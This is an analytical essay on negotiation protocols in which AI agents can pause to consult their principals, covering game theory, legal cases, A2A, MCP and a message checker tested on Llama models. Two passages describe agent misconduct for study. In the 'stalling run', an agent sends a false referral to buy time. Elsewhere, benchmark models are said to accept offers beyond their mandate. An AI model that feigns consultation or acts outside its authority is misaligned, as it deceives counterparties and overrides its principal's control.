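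Indexed prices work well if there is a public price to follow. The convention allows an offer to state how the price will be calculated instead of naming a sum, so a supplier could tie its offer to a metals index. An index that tracked the market perfectly would make the option worthless. Finished pumps have no such index, and a steel index would cover only part of their cost. The manufacturer would also have to approve a formula or a maximum, because approval of $62,000 doesn't extend to $62,300.

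An exception for material change lets the supplier withdraw the offer if something important happens during the referral. In the table, this exception removes both the option and the protection, because the price always moves by more than 5. The exception makes more sense when most movements are small. If the price were equally likely to end at 90, 98, 102 or 110, an unrestricted freeze would be worth 3 to the buyer. With the exception, the freeze would be worth 0.5, and the offer would still be there half the time.

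The exception needs a trigger that both sides can check. If the supplier only has to claim that its costs have risen or that another customer has appeared, that claim is as hard to verify as the buyer's claim to be consulting. A published index passing an agreed level would avoid this. The official comment to section 2-205 supports such a design, since it lets a merchant make an offer firm until a particular event occurs, provided that the event happens within the three months.

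## Penalties for tougher demands after a referral

A freeze ends when the referral ends, so the buyer's agent could return at four o'clock and offer $56,000 instead of its earlier $58,000. It can blame the manufacturer for the lower offer, even if the manufacturer's instructions were flexible. A protocol can discourage this by rejecting the tougher offer or charging for it, but it first needs a way to identify tougher offers.

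### What counts as tougher

If price is the only issue, the protocol just has to compare two numbers, but the choice of numbers matters. Suppose it compares the first offer after the referral with the last one before it. The buyer's agent can then drop to $56,000 just before it announces the referral, or repeat $58,000 on its return and drop a round later. To prevent both tricks, the protocol has to compare every later offer $y$ with all the offers $x_1, \dots, x_n$ that the agent made before the referral. The agent has escalated if

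$$u(y) < \max_i u(x_i),$$

where $u$ is the counterparty's utility function. In other words, the new offer is worse for the counterparty than the best earlier one.

Turning down the supplier's $62,000 is not an escalation, because the buyer's own position stays at $58,000. If it were, an agent could never report an honest refusal without being penalized. But a new demand can be an escalation even when the price stays the same. If the buyer's agent comes back with $58,000 and also asks for free installation, the offer is worse for the supplier. The protocol therefore has to treat the agent as having asked for nothing on any issue that nobody has raised.

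### Offers with several parts

Suppose the supplier's agent offers a price of $62,000, delivery in 21 days and a 24-month warranty. After a referral to head office, it offers $61,000 with the same delivery date but only a 12-month warranty. Under the first set of weights used earlier for the manufacturer (0.6 for price, 0.25 for delivery and 0.15 for warranty), the package's score falls from 0.495 to 0.405, so the change is an escalation. Under the second set (0.9, 0.05 and 0.05), the score rises from 0.275 to 0.315, so the same change is a concession.

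| Test | Verdict on the supplier's new offer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No issue may get worse | Escalation | Forbids trades that both sides would like |
| At least one issue must get better | No escalation | An agent can cut the warranty and take a dollar off the price |
| Utility functions that the sides declare in advance | Depends on the declared weights | The sides can misstate their weights, and the protocol has to keep them secret |
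| The counterparty's complaint | Depends on what the manufacturer's agent says | A side that receives the fee has a reason to complain every time |

The strict issue-by-issue test harms honest consultation most, because an agent often makes a referral to find out whether its principal would give up something on one issue to gain on another.

Using declared utilities would allow such trades, but a party can gain by declaring false ones. *Bilateral Negotiation* (Endriss, 2006) gives an example with two postal workers, Ann and Bob, who divide their deliveries by a rule based on the tasks they declare. Both have letters for the same two addresses. If both are honest, each can expect to save a distance of 3, but if Bob hides one of his letters, he saves 4 and Ann saves only 2. A manufacturer could similarly overstate how much it cares about the warranty, so that any cut triggers a penalty.

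The counterparty can judge whether a demand has become tougher more easily than the protocol can. Endriss (2006) points out in *Monotonic Concession Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation* that each of two negotiators can check whether the other has conceded from its own utility function alone, while an outside observer would need to know that function too. But the manufacturer's agent may not know its principal's weights, or may know them and lie to collect a fee.

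Instead of paying the manufacturer, the protocol could let it accept the earlier offer of $62,000 with the longer warranty. This would make false complaints less attractive, because a manufacturer that prefers the new package has no reason to use this right. Nobody would need to establish why it prefers that package. However, the supplier would have to honour its old offer even if its costs had risen.

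### Talks in which nobody may retreat

The strictest version of the rule is older than any of these designs. Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin named it the monotonic concession protocol in their 1994 book *Rules of Encounter*. It applies in every round, whether or not anyone has consulted a principal. In Endriss's account, it works as follows:

1. Both agents propose a deal at the same time.
2. If either agent likes the other's proposal at least as much as its own, they have a deal. If both do, a coin toss decides between the two proposals.
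3. Otherwise, each agent either proposes something better for the other side or repeats its last proposal.
4. If neither agent concedes in a round, the talks fail and both get nothing.

With a finite number of possible deals, the talks must end, because no agent can go back to an earlier position and every round without a concession is the last. The protocol doesn't tell an agent when to concede. The usual answer comes from the Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen, who proposed in 1930 that the side with more to lose from failure should give way. He measured each side's willingness to risk failure as

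$$Z_i = \frac{u_i(x_i) - u_i(x_j)}{u_i(x_i)},$$

where $x_i$ is side $i$'s own proposal and $x_j$ the other side's. The numerator is what it would lose by accepting the other proposal, and the denominator what it would lose if the talks failed.

In the pump negotiation, the manufacturer would pay up to $64,000 and the supplier would take $54,000. Suppose the buyer's agent proposes $56,000 and the supplier's agent $63,000. The buyer would gain $8,000 at its own price and $1,000 at the supplier's, so its value is 7/8. The supplier would gain $9,000 and $2,000, which gives 7/9. The supplier has the lower value and concedes, by just enough to make the buyer concede next. If prices move in steps of $100, the talks begin like this:

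| Buyer's proposal | Supplier's proposal | Buyer's $Z$ | Supplier's $Z$ | Next to concede |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $56,000 | $63,000 | 0.875 | 0.778 | Supplier |
| $56,000 | $61,900 | 0.738 | 0.747 | Buyer |
| $56,200 | $61,900 | 0.731 | 0.722 | Supplier |
| $56,200 | $61,700 | 0.705 | 0.714 | Buyer |

They agree on $59,000, the price that maximizes the product of their gains. John Harsanyi showed in 1956 that two agents using Zeuthen's strategy always reach a deal that maximizes this product.

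The strategy has a weak point at the end. If both sides are one step from agreement and have the same value of $Z$, both are supposed to concede, although one concession would be enough. An agent that expects the other to follow the strategy does better by holding out, but if both hold out, the talks fail.

A larger difficulty is that each agent has to know the other's utility function to work out what counts as a concession and how much to concede. The buyer's agent doesn't know that the supplier would take $54,000. It can check whether the supplier has conceded, but when the deal covers several issues, it may not know which changes to its own offer would be concessions to the supplier.

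The protocol also handles pauses badly. An agent that never moves would stall the talks, so Endriss suggests a time limit, such as one minute, after which silence counts as a refusal to concede. If the buyer's agent spent that minute waiting to hear from the manufacturer, and the supplier also refused to concede in that round, the talks would fail.

Winoto and colleagues, whom Endriss cites, object to the ban on tougher demands in markets where values change over time. A buyer of fresh fish may be right to offer less in the afternoon than in the morning. The same objection applies to referrals, because an agent consults partly to find out whether anything has changed.

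### When the referral brings bad news

Suppose a supplier offers goods at 100, expecting them to cost 95. The buyer values them at 120. The supplier's agent then consults its production department, and there is a 30% chance of learning that the goods will cost 105. A deal would still create a surplus of 15, and the two sides could split it at a price of 110, for instance, leaving 10 for the buyer and 5 for the supplier. If the price may not rise, the supplier walks away instead of selling at a loss. The expected loss of surplus is

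$$0.3 \times (120 - 105) = 4.5.$$

The rule is meant to protect the buyer, but at a price of 110 the buyer would have received two thirds of that surplus, so it loses twice as much as the supplier.

The supplier can avoid this by asking for 105 from the start, or by checking its costs before making an offer. The table gives each side's average gain.

| Rule and response | Price if costs are 95 | Price if costs are 105 | Supplier's gain | Buyer's gain | Total |
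|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price may rise | 100 | 110 | 5 | 17 | 22 |
| Price may not rise | 100 | No deal | 3.5 | 14 | 17.5 |
| Price may not rise, supplier asks 105 at once | 105 | 105 | 7 | 15 | 22 |
| Supplier checks its costs first | 100 | 110 | 5 | 17 | 22, less the cost of checking |

Padding the offer works well here if every buyer is willing to pay 105. Even the buyer does better than under the unpadded offer, because it never loses the deal. But a buyer that values the goods at only 102 would refuse, which loses an average of 4.9 in surplus that an offer of 100 would have captured. Padding does more harm than good once such buyers make up more than about 48% of the market.

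Consulting before the first offer avoids both problems, and a penalty for later increases gives principals a reason to brief their agents properly. But the supplier then has to check its costs for every enquiry, including those that lead nowhere. If only one enquiry in four becomes a serious negotiation, the supplier makes four checks to save 4.5, so checking early pays off only if each check costs less than about 1.1. Early checks also miss later cost increases.

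Replacing the ban with a fee doesn't separate honest suppliers from dishonest ones. A supplier whose costs are still 95 could claim they had risen and ask for 110. If the buyer accepts, the supplier earns an extra 10 from the lie. An honest supplier whose costs have risen to 105 gains only 5 from the same price, since it would otherwise walk away. Any fee that stops the lie therefore stops the honest increase too. Asking for more than 110 doesn't help, because it raises both gains equally.

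The buyer can deter the lie by sometimes refusing the increase. If a refusal ends the talks, the dishonest supplier risks a certain gain of 5 for a possible gain of 15, while the honest one has nothing to lose. But the buyer would have to refuse more than two thirds of increases to make lying unprofitable, and it would lose the same share of its deals with honest suppliers. Proof of the higher costs, such as an invoice from the supplier's vendor, would deter lying with much less loss to the buyer if it were available.

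### Refused offers that set a floor

A ban on retreat can also delay agreement when nobody's costs change. *Deadline Effects and Inefficient Delay in Bargaining with Endogenous Commitment* (Fershtman and Seidmann, 1993) models bargaining in which a side that rejects an offer can't later accept a worse one. If there is a deadline and both sides are patient enough, they don't agree until the deadline.

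Calabuig, Cunyat and Olcina (2002), in *Commitment and choice of partner in a negotiation with a deadline*, use a simple version in which only the seller is bound in this way. The buyer makes every offer until the last round, when a coin toss decides who makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. We can apply this to the pumps, with a surplus of $10,000 that shrinks by 1% per round.

Without the commitment, each side can expect $5,000 from the coin toss. One round earlier, that is worth $4,950, so the manufacturer offers the supplier a gain of $4,950 and they have a deal. With the commitment, a supplier that refuses a gain of $x$ gets all $10,000 if it wins the toss and still gets $x$ if it loses, because the manufacturer knows that it can't accept less. It will therefore accept an offer only if

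$$x \ge 0.99 \times \frac{10{,}000 + x}{2}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad x \ge 9{,}802.$$

An acceptable offer would leave the manufacturer $198, so it does better to offer nothing and wait for the toss, which is worth $4,950 to it. The same reasoning applies in earlier rounds. If the talks start ten rounds before the deadline, the two sides together lose about $956 by waiting. The supplier gains nothing from its commitment, because the manufacturer never makes a serious offer for it to refuse.

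A rule that forbids the manufacturer from worsening its offers has exactly the same effect in this model. The final offer can't be worse than any earlier one, so the supplier gains by refusing early offers and the manufacturer keeps them low. A penalty that applies only after a referral is milder, but an agent that expects to consult its principal still has a reason to save its better offers until after the referral.

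The commitment may also arise without any rule. Calabuig and colleagues explain that a representative would find it hard to justify accepting a worse offer than one it had already turned down. This could be especially awkward after a referral, because the principal has seen the better offer. Calabuig and colleagues also cite a 2000 experiment with people, by Schotter and colleagues, in which negotiations through representatives were substantially less efficient.

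Two changes can remove the delay. One is competition. If the seller can turn to a second buyer who values the goods highly enough, Calabuig and colleagues find that the sides agree immediately and the seller gets a higher price. The other is to make retreat possible at a price. In their general model, the seller can accept less than it has refused by paying $\lambda$ for each dollar of the reduction, up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the refused amount. The delay disappears if

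$$\varepsilon \ge \frac{1}{1+\lambda}.$$

If each dollar of retreat costs a dollar, the seller must be able to give up at least half of the gain it refused. Suppose it refused a gain of $6,000. If the buyer wins the toss, it can offer $3,000, which leaves the seller with nothing after its $3,000 cost of retreating. The earlier refusal no longer protects the seller, so the seller has no reason to hold out.

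The deadline in these models need not be fixed. *Partially revocable commitments in a negotiation with a deadline* (Calabuig, Cunyat and Olcina, 2004) models a negotiation in which, after any rejection, the next offer may be the last chance for a deal. Delay again occurs if the commitment is hard enough to revoke. If it is easy to revoke, an immediate agreement is possible but not certain. The paper also suggests that a principal might hide its deadline from its own agent until the last moment, because an agent that knows the deadline bargains from a weaker position.

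### Fees for withdrawing

A protocol could also charge a side for worsening its offer, and the same calculation shows that it matters who receives the fee. Suppose the manufacturer has to pay 10% of any reduction in its offer to the supplier. If it wins the coin toss, it will still withdraw its earlier offer and pay the fee.

If the platform keeps the fee, the supplier gains nothing by refusing an early offer, and the sides agree at once. If the supplier receives the fee, refusing an offer gives it a claim to future payment. One round before the deadline, the supplier would then want at least $5,208, leaving the manufacturer $4,792. The manufacturer would rather offer nothing and wait, because waiting gives it an expected $4,950. So even a small fee can bring the delay back if it goes to the other side. Paying the fee to the platform avoids this but takes money out of the deal.

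Tuomas Sandholm and Victor Lesser's leveled commitment contracts use withdrawal fees at a later stage. Either side can leave a contract by paying a fee that the contract sets in advance. In the example with uncertain costs, suppose the supplier has agreed to sell at 100 and would have to pay the buyer 20 to withdraw. If its costs rise to 105, it delivers and loses 5 rather than pay 20. If they rise to 130, it pays the 20 rather than lose 30. Withdrawing is the right outcome in that case, because the goods would cost more than the buyer thinks they are worth.

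This fee preserves the surplus of 4.5 that a ban on raising the price would lose. But it works this well only because 20 is exactly what the buyer gains from the deal, and the buyer would have reason to exaggerate that figure. The supplier also bears the whole risk, and its average gain falls to 2. To get the same effect before the two sides have agreed on anything, a protocol would have to make the supplier's offer binding.

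### Judging the motive or the result

US labour law takes neither approach. It requires unions and employers to bargain in good faith but not to make concessions, as Labor Relations Update (2021) explains. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) has to consider all the circumstances, and a tougher proposal is unlawful only if its purpose is to prevent agreement.

The closest parallel to a referral is a 2014 transit union case described in the National Law Review. The union's negotiators put an employer's final offer to a vote, and the employees overwhelmingly rejected it and authorised a strike. The union then made new demands and reopened points that the two sides had tentatively agreed on. The NLRB's Division of Advice found no bad faith. Many of the demands answered the employees' specific objections, and the vote had strengthened the union's position, which was a legitimate reason to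 ask for more. The monotonic concession protocol would have forbidden the new demands.

In *Carey Salt Co. v. National Labor Relations Board* (2013), the employer toughened its offer. In March 2010 the union asked the company for a final offer that its members could vote on. The offer added a wage increase but left out terms on hazard pay that the company had included in earlier proposals. An issue-by-issue test would have counted the offer as an escalation. After the members rejected it, the company quickly declared a deadlock and imposed its terms.

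A federal appeals court agreed with the NLRB that the company had acted in bad faith by ending the talks this way, since the union had said it would continue negotiating after a rejection. But the court found no substantial evidence that the tougher offer was part of the plan, and held that the label "regressive" has no legal force by itself. According to Prager (2014), in *Union's Rejection of Company's "Final" Proposal Does Not Always Signify Impasse*, the company became responsible for wages lost in the strike that followed.

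A test of motive protects an honest agent that returns with bad news, but it is slow and needs evidence from inside the organisation. The appeals court ruled more than three and a half years after the offer, relying partly on the chief executive's plan for an "end game". A negotiation protocol has to be applied faster and without access to such documents.

English civil procedure has a test that doesn't depend on motive. Under Part 36 of the Civil Procedure Rules, a claimant who refuses a defendant's formal offer and then does no better at trial normally has to pay the defendant's legal costs from when the period for accepting the offer ended. A protocol could apply the same idea to the pumps. If the buyer's agent refused $62,000 after its referral and later agreed to $62,500 on the same terms, it would pay a charge for the delay since the refusal. If it got the price down to $61,000, it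 would owe no delay charge, however tough its demands had been in between.

This would spare agents whose tougher demands prove justified, but it would also charge an honest agent that misjudged how low the supplier would go. The comparison with a court is limited because a judge decides the outcome of a trial, whereas the supplier helps decide the final price. The supplier could therefore refuse to go below $62,000 in order to collect the payment. If the talks failed, there would be no final price to compare with the refused offer.

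## Adding a referral move to an alternating-offers protocol

A plain alternating-offers protocol can't limit referrals because it has no message for announcing one. The version below adds two moves, REFER and RETURN. It is a worked example and has not been published or tested.

```
SETTINGS
  budget       1 referral per side
  window       8 hours
  turn_limit   30 minutes
  talk_limit   40 hours, not counting referrals

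STATE
  mover        the side whose turn it is
  standing     the offers that the mover may accept
  left[side]   the referrals that a side has left
  mode         TALK or REFERRAL
  timer        time since the mover or the mode last changed

In TALK, the mover sends one of:
  ACCEPT(x)    x must be in standing; deal on x; stop
  LEAVE        no deal; stop
  OFFER(x)     standing := {x}; mover := other side
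  REFER        requires left[mover] > 0 and a standing offer
               left[mover] := left[mover] - 1; mode := REFERRAL

In REFERRAL:
  the mover may send RETURN(m), where m is ACCEPT, LEAVE or OFFER
               mode := TALK; carry out m
  the other side may send ADD(x)
               standing := standing + {x}

When timer reaches turn_limit in TALK, or window in REFERRAL:
  standing := {}; mode := TALK; mover := other side

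When total time in TALK reaches talk_limit:
  no deal; stop

Reject every other message.
```

The waiting side's offer is frozen during a referral because that side can't withdraw it or leave the negotiation. It can still add further offers. An added offer doesn't replace the old one, so the protocol needs no rule for judging whether it is better.

Silence counts as a rejection, and the next move goes to the other side. This also applies to an agent that goes quiet without announcing a referral, so an agent can't avoid the referral budget by staying silent. RETURN must include a move, so an agent can't come back and then pause for another half hour. Every negotiation ends within 56 hours, which allows for 40 hours of talks and one eight-hour referral per side.

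With a referral budget of zero, this protocol is the plain alternating-offers protocol with a turn limit. A charge for time would add a line to RETURN, and a penalty for tougher demands would add a line to OFFER. The two runs that follow include neither.

### The honest run

On Monday at ten, the supplier offers the pumps for $62,000, with delivery in 21 days and a 24-month warranty (package A). The buyer's agent must ask the manufacturer before accepting it.

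| Time | Move | Offers the buyer may accept | Buyer's referrals left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Supplier: OFFER(A) | A | 1 |
| 10:00 | Buyer: REFER | A, until 18:00 | 0 |
| 12:00 | Supplier: ADD(B) | A and B, until 18:00 | 0 |
| 16:00 | Buyer: RETURN(ACCEPT(A)) | Deal on A | 0 |

Package B costs $60,000, with delivery in 30 days and the standard warranty. The buyer's agent has the authority to accept it at noon but loses nothing by waiting, because neither offer can lapse before six o'clock. At four the manufacturer says it prefers A. With the first set of weights used earlier, where price has a weight of 0.6, A scores 0.495 and B scores 0.24. That difference is worth as much to the manufacturer as a $4,250 price cut. If A's faster delivery and longer warranty cost the supplier $1,000, the supplier also does better with A, by $1,000.

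Under the plain protocol with the same turn limit, the buyer's agent must reply by 10:30. It rejects A by repeating its offer of $58,000. If the supplier then proposes B, the agent can accept it and has no instructions that favour A. The two sides have an authorised deal more than five hours sooner, but both are worse off.

The referral doesn't always improve the deal. With the second set of weights, which gives price a weight of 0.9, B is better for the manufacturer by the equivalent of about $940. The manufacturer would tell its agent at four o'clock to take B, a deal the plain protocol would have produced at 10:30. If both sets of weights are equally likely, the referral is worth $2,125 on average to the manufacturer, before any cost of waiting.

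### The stalling run

Now suppose the manufacturer told its agent last week that it would pay $62,000 for package A. The agent has nothing to ask the manufacturer, but it still sends REFER at ten and spends the day seeking a lower price from other makers.

| Time | Move | Offers the buyer may accept | Buyer's referrals left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Supplier: OFFER(A) | A | 1 |
| 10:00 | Buyer: REFER | A, until 18:00 | 0 |
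| 12:00 | Supplier: ADD(B) | A and B, until 18:00 | 0 |
| 17:59 | Buyer: RETURN(ACCEPT(A)) or RETURN(LEAVE) | Deal on A, or no deal | 0 |

If there is a 30% chance that another maker will sell the same package for $60,000, the manufacturer gains an average of $600 by stalling. The supplier has to keep its offer open all day, so it can't sell its only batch of pumps to another customer who offers $63,000 at noon.

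The plain protocol with a turn limit prevents this stall better than the protocol with referrals. It gives the agent only 30 minutes to look for another price, and the chance of finding one is about 2%, so the average gain from stalling falls to $44. The referral move therefore restores an opportunity that the turn limit had removed. A plain protocol with no turn limit is worse than either, because a silent agent can hold the offer open until the deadline.

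Stalling works differently against an agent that concedes as time passes. Suppose the supplier's agent uses the late-conceding formula from earlier to lower its price for package A from $65,000 to $54,000 over the 40 hours of talks. Its price reaches $62,000 after about 31 hours, and another eight hours of talks would lower it to about $55,500. But a referral stops the talk clock, so if the agent counts time the way the protocol does, it still asks $62,000 at six o'clock.

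However, the buyer's agent can use this tactic without referrals, so limiting them won't prevent it. The agent can send a low offer every half hour, and the supplier's agent will keep lowering its price.

### How the rules interact

A freeze costs more when the consultation window is longer. With the daily price movement of $100 assumed earlier, an eight-hour freeze gives the buyer an option worth about $23. But eight hours is too short for many honest principals. In the earlier calculation, where 10% of principals were away for three days, the window had to last 78 hours to cut off only 5% of honest referrals. A 78-hour freeze is worth about $72, three times as much.

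The supplier's offer doesn't have to stay binding for the whole referral. The protocol could release the supplier from its offer after eight hours but let the referral run for 78 hours. An agent whose principal replied on the third day could then still return to the talks, but the price would no longer be guaranteed.

A tight budget combined with a penalty for tougher demands can push an agent to decide alone. Take an agent that sees an 80% chance that its principal would approve an offer outside its mandate. Accepting the offer is worth 100 to the principal if it would have approved, and −200 if it would have refused. On average, deciding alone is worth

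$$0.8 \times 100 - 0.2 \times 200 = 40,$$

while asking first is worth 80. Suppose the budget makes it worth 25 to save the referral for later. Suppose also that the penalty costs 20 on average, because the principal may tell the agent to toughen its position. With only one of these rules, asking is still worth at least 55. With both, it is worth 35, and the agent does better for its principal by guessing. An agent that always respects its mandate would refuse the offer instead, but not all of the models in Liu's benchmark were that careful.

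The penalty also favours agents that never consult, because they can toughen their demands without incurring it. Applying it to every tougher demand, with or without a referral, would remove that advantage but also extend the harm to sides whose costs have really changed.

Charging for time during a referral penalizes an honest agent twice, because each referral already uses up part of its allowance. In the earlier example, an agent with one referral for two questions, each worth between 0 and 100 to refer, had an expected value of 62.5. A charge of 20 per referral reduces this to 43.5, and nearly all of the loss is the charge itself. The agent's choices hardly change. It now refers the first question if that is worth more than 52, compared with 50 before, and it skips a second question worth less than 20. A stall worth 40 is still worthwhile at this charge. A charge of 50 would stop the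 stall but leave the honest agent with an expected value of only 19.5.

The charge does still encourage agents to return promptly, which a budget doesn't.

### Which classical results still hold

| | Plain alternating offers | With a referral move |
|---|---|---|
| Authority assumed | The agent may accept any deal | The agent may have to ask its principal |
| Treatment of silence | Depends on the design: the offer stays open until the deadline or lapses at a turn limit | The offer lapses after 30 minutes in ordinary talks or eight hours in a referral |
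| Known theoretical results | With full information and costly delay, one equilibrium split and immediate agreement | The same result if a referral brings no new information or authority; no general result |
| Main distortion | Agents settle for what they are allowed to accept, exceed their authority or send misleading filler offers | Agents ration their referrals, and the side that refers gets a free option |

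Rubinstein's result still holds in one special case, where both sides know everything, a referral can't change anyone's limit, and both sides lose something by waiting. Once neither side has any referrals left, the game is the same as Rubinstein's and has the same split. A referral before that point would only delay this split, so neither side makes one.

His price formula no longer follows if a referral can raise the agent's limit. In the earlier case, the buyer's discount factor is 0.80, the supplier's is 0.90 and the buyer's agent may pay at most $60,000. If nobody can raise that limit, the supplier accepts $59,400. But if both sides know that the manufacturer would raise it on request, the supplier could refuse the first offer, propose $61,143 and wait for the agent to get permission.

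If the referral takes one extra round, that plan is worth $5,786 to the supplier today, so the buyer's agent has to offer $59,786. The sides still agree at once, but the possibility of a referral costs the manufacturer $386. If the referral takes no extra time, the plan is worth $6,429. The agent can't match that within its limit, so the first offer fails and the sides agree a round later. A slow principal therefore helps the buyer, much as Schelling's distant board of directors did.

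If a referral brings new information, Rubinstein's proof no longer applies, because he assumed that neither side had anything to learn. The models of delay with private information don't provide a replacement. Cramton's has a continuum of equilibria, and no bargainer in these models can consult someone who knows more.

Once referrals are allowed, formulas that base concessions on the fraction of time elapsed need a rule for whether referral time counts. The monotonic concession protocol ends the talks after any round without a concession, so it would need an exception for referrals. In the stacked protocol for three or more parties, one party's referral delays all the others, so five parties that each make one eight-hour referral could add 40 hours to the talks.

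### Pauses and limits in current systems

In the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol, one agent can give another a task, and the task can pause while the second agent waits for input or authorisation. Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026) describes nine possible task states, including one for each of these interruptions.

Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, an agent that needs more input sets the task to "input-required". The client (the agent or program that sent the task) continues by sending a message with the same task identifier. The rules for these exchanges don't limit how often a task may pause for input or how long it may wait. An agent may let old conversations expire under its own policy, which it should document.

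These states don't work well as referral moves. If the supplier's agent runs the task and the buyer's agent is the client, only the supplier's agent can change the state. When the supplier's agent makes an offer and waits, the task shows "input-required" whether the buyer's agent is thinking, asking the manufacturer or stalling.

However, A2A allows extensions. An agent can mark one as required, and a client that doesn't declare support for it gets an error. A negotiation platform could add REFER and RETURN this way and refuse agents that don't support them.

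The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent or other application to tools and data. MCP's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) describes how a tool requests input from the user in the protocol's 28 July 2026 version. The tool's server ends the request with an "input_required" result, and the client gets the answer and resends the request with the answer attached. The server must not assume that the client will retry. It may request input repeatedly until it has what it needs, so MCP has no referral budget.

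Model Context Protocol (MCP) does have something close to a consultation window. A server can give the client a block of saved data to send back with the answer, and MCP recommends that this data expire after a short time. It also recommends tying the data to the user and the main details of the original request, so in the pump negotiation, the manufacturer's approval of $62,000 would not carry over to a request for $63,000. These precautions don't stop a client from using the same approval twice, so a server that needs approvals to be single-use has to enforce that separately. MCP handles the exchange between the manufacturer and its own agent's tools, and the supplier doesn't see that exchange.

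Lorenzoni, Alencar and Cowan's *LLM-X* (2026) proposes a message exchange for people's personal agents that supports alternating offers with deadlines. Each offer specifies how long it is valid and the conditions for accepting it, and a gateway checks every counter-offer before delivering it. The protocol has no referral message, so an agent that needs to consult someone must do so before the offer expires.

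Lorenzoni and colleagues tested scripted Python programs in which one agent asked up to twelve others for proposals, but they did not test alternating offers. In the longest run, which lasted twelve hours, the average response time was about six milliseconds, so the gateway's checks would add almost no time to a referral that takes hours. The experiments don't show how language models or their principals would behave.

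The GAIA design for business negotiation covers authority in most detail. When the agent needs approval, the software sends the principal a summary, the problem and a set of options. The design sets no time limit for the principal's answer, although it has a timeout for a silent counterparty.

Zhao and Li also suggest that in this situation the agent might tell the supplier, for example, that its approved range is $50,000 to $60,000 and that it can ask for permission to go higher. This explains the pause honestly, but it also reveals the most the agent can offer without approval and that this limit might move. A REFER message with no reason attached would reveal less.

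### Checking messages against the rules

Software between the two agents could enforce many of these rules. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) proposes a checker for A2A that compares each message with a written set of rules before the other agent receives it. For alternating offers, these rules include turn numbers that rise by one and a deadline that nobody can change. The checker sends a message that breaks a firm rule back to the sender and forwards a merely suspicious one with a note.

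One proposed rule requires an agent to state a reason if it makes offers that are worse for itself two turns in a row. The rule is meant to catch confused agents, but it would also flag ordinary bargaining, where two concessions in a row are normal. The checker would also need to know the agent's preferences to tell which offers are worse for it.

Albayaydh and Zhao tested the idea on a task in which two agents divide 100 units each of two goods. One agent values the first good twice as much as the second, and the other has the opposite preference. Total value is highest when each agent gets all of the good it prefers. Splitting both goods evenly achieves only 75% of that maximum.

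The experiment had three conditions: free conversation, fixed message types without the checker, and fixed message types with it. Each condition had 30 trials with each of two open Meta models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 4 Scout. Each model negotiated with a copy of itself.

| Model | Condition | Trials with a deal | Average share of best total value, deals only | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
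| Llama 3.1 8B | Free conversation | 90% | 75.3% | 10.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed messages | 100% | 75.8% | 15.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed messages and checker | 100% | 78.2% | 8.3 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Free conversation | 93.3% | 76.1% | 9.3 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Fixed messages | 100% | 83.5% | 6.6 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Fixed messages and checker | 100% | 82.8% | 5.8 points |

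The fixed messages may have had little effect on how often the agents agreed. When Albayaydh and Zhao read the smaller model's three conversations recorded as failures, they found that two had ended in agreements their software had missed. The model's true success rate in free conversation was therefore about 97%.

The checker hardly changed the average result. Albayaydh and Zhao emphasise that it made results more consistent for both models. For Llama 3.1 8B, the spread fell from 15.2 to 8.3 points, which is more than chance would normally produce. For Llama 4 Scout, it fell from 6.6 to 5.8, which is small enough to be chance, according to a standard F-test on the published figures. The paper doesn't report how often the checker intervened, so it is hard to tell what caused the improvement. Both models are small and old by current standards.

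In a second experiment, three agents bid in a sealed auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, so the best strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth. The winning bid matched that value in all 30 auctions with Llama 4 Scout, but in only one of 30 with Llama 3.1 8B. A charge for delay also works through incentives, so it relies on agents to work out their best response, whereas the checker can enforce a budget or a consultation window by rejecting a second REFER or a late RETURN.

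For the protocol at the start of this section, a checker could count referrals, run both timers, keep frozen offers open and clear them when the window closes. It could also detect a tougher demand if price were the only issue, but for offers with several parts it would need one of the imperfect tests described earlier. Albayaydh and Zhao's checker returns faulty messages by setting the task to "input-required", so a referral would need a separate signal.

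The checker couldn't distinguish a genuine consultation from a false one. Albayaydh and Zhao acknowledge that it can't detect manipulation in messages that follow the rules, and a false REFER follows the rules. Its logs of the two pump runs would be identical until four o'clock. After that, they would differ only in the time of the RETURN and perhaps in the move that came with it, and an honest agent with a slow principal could produce the same log as the stalling agent.
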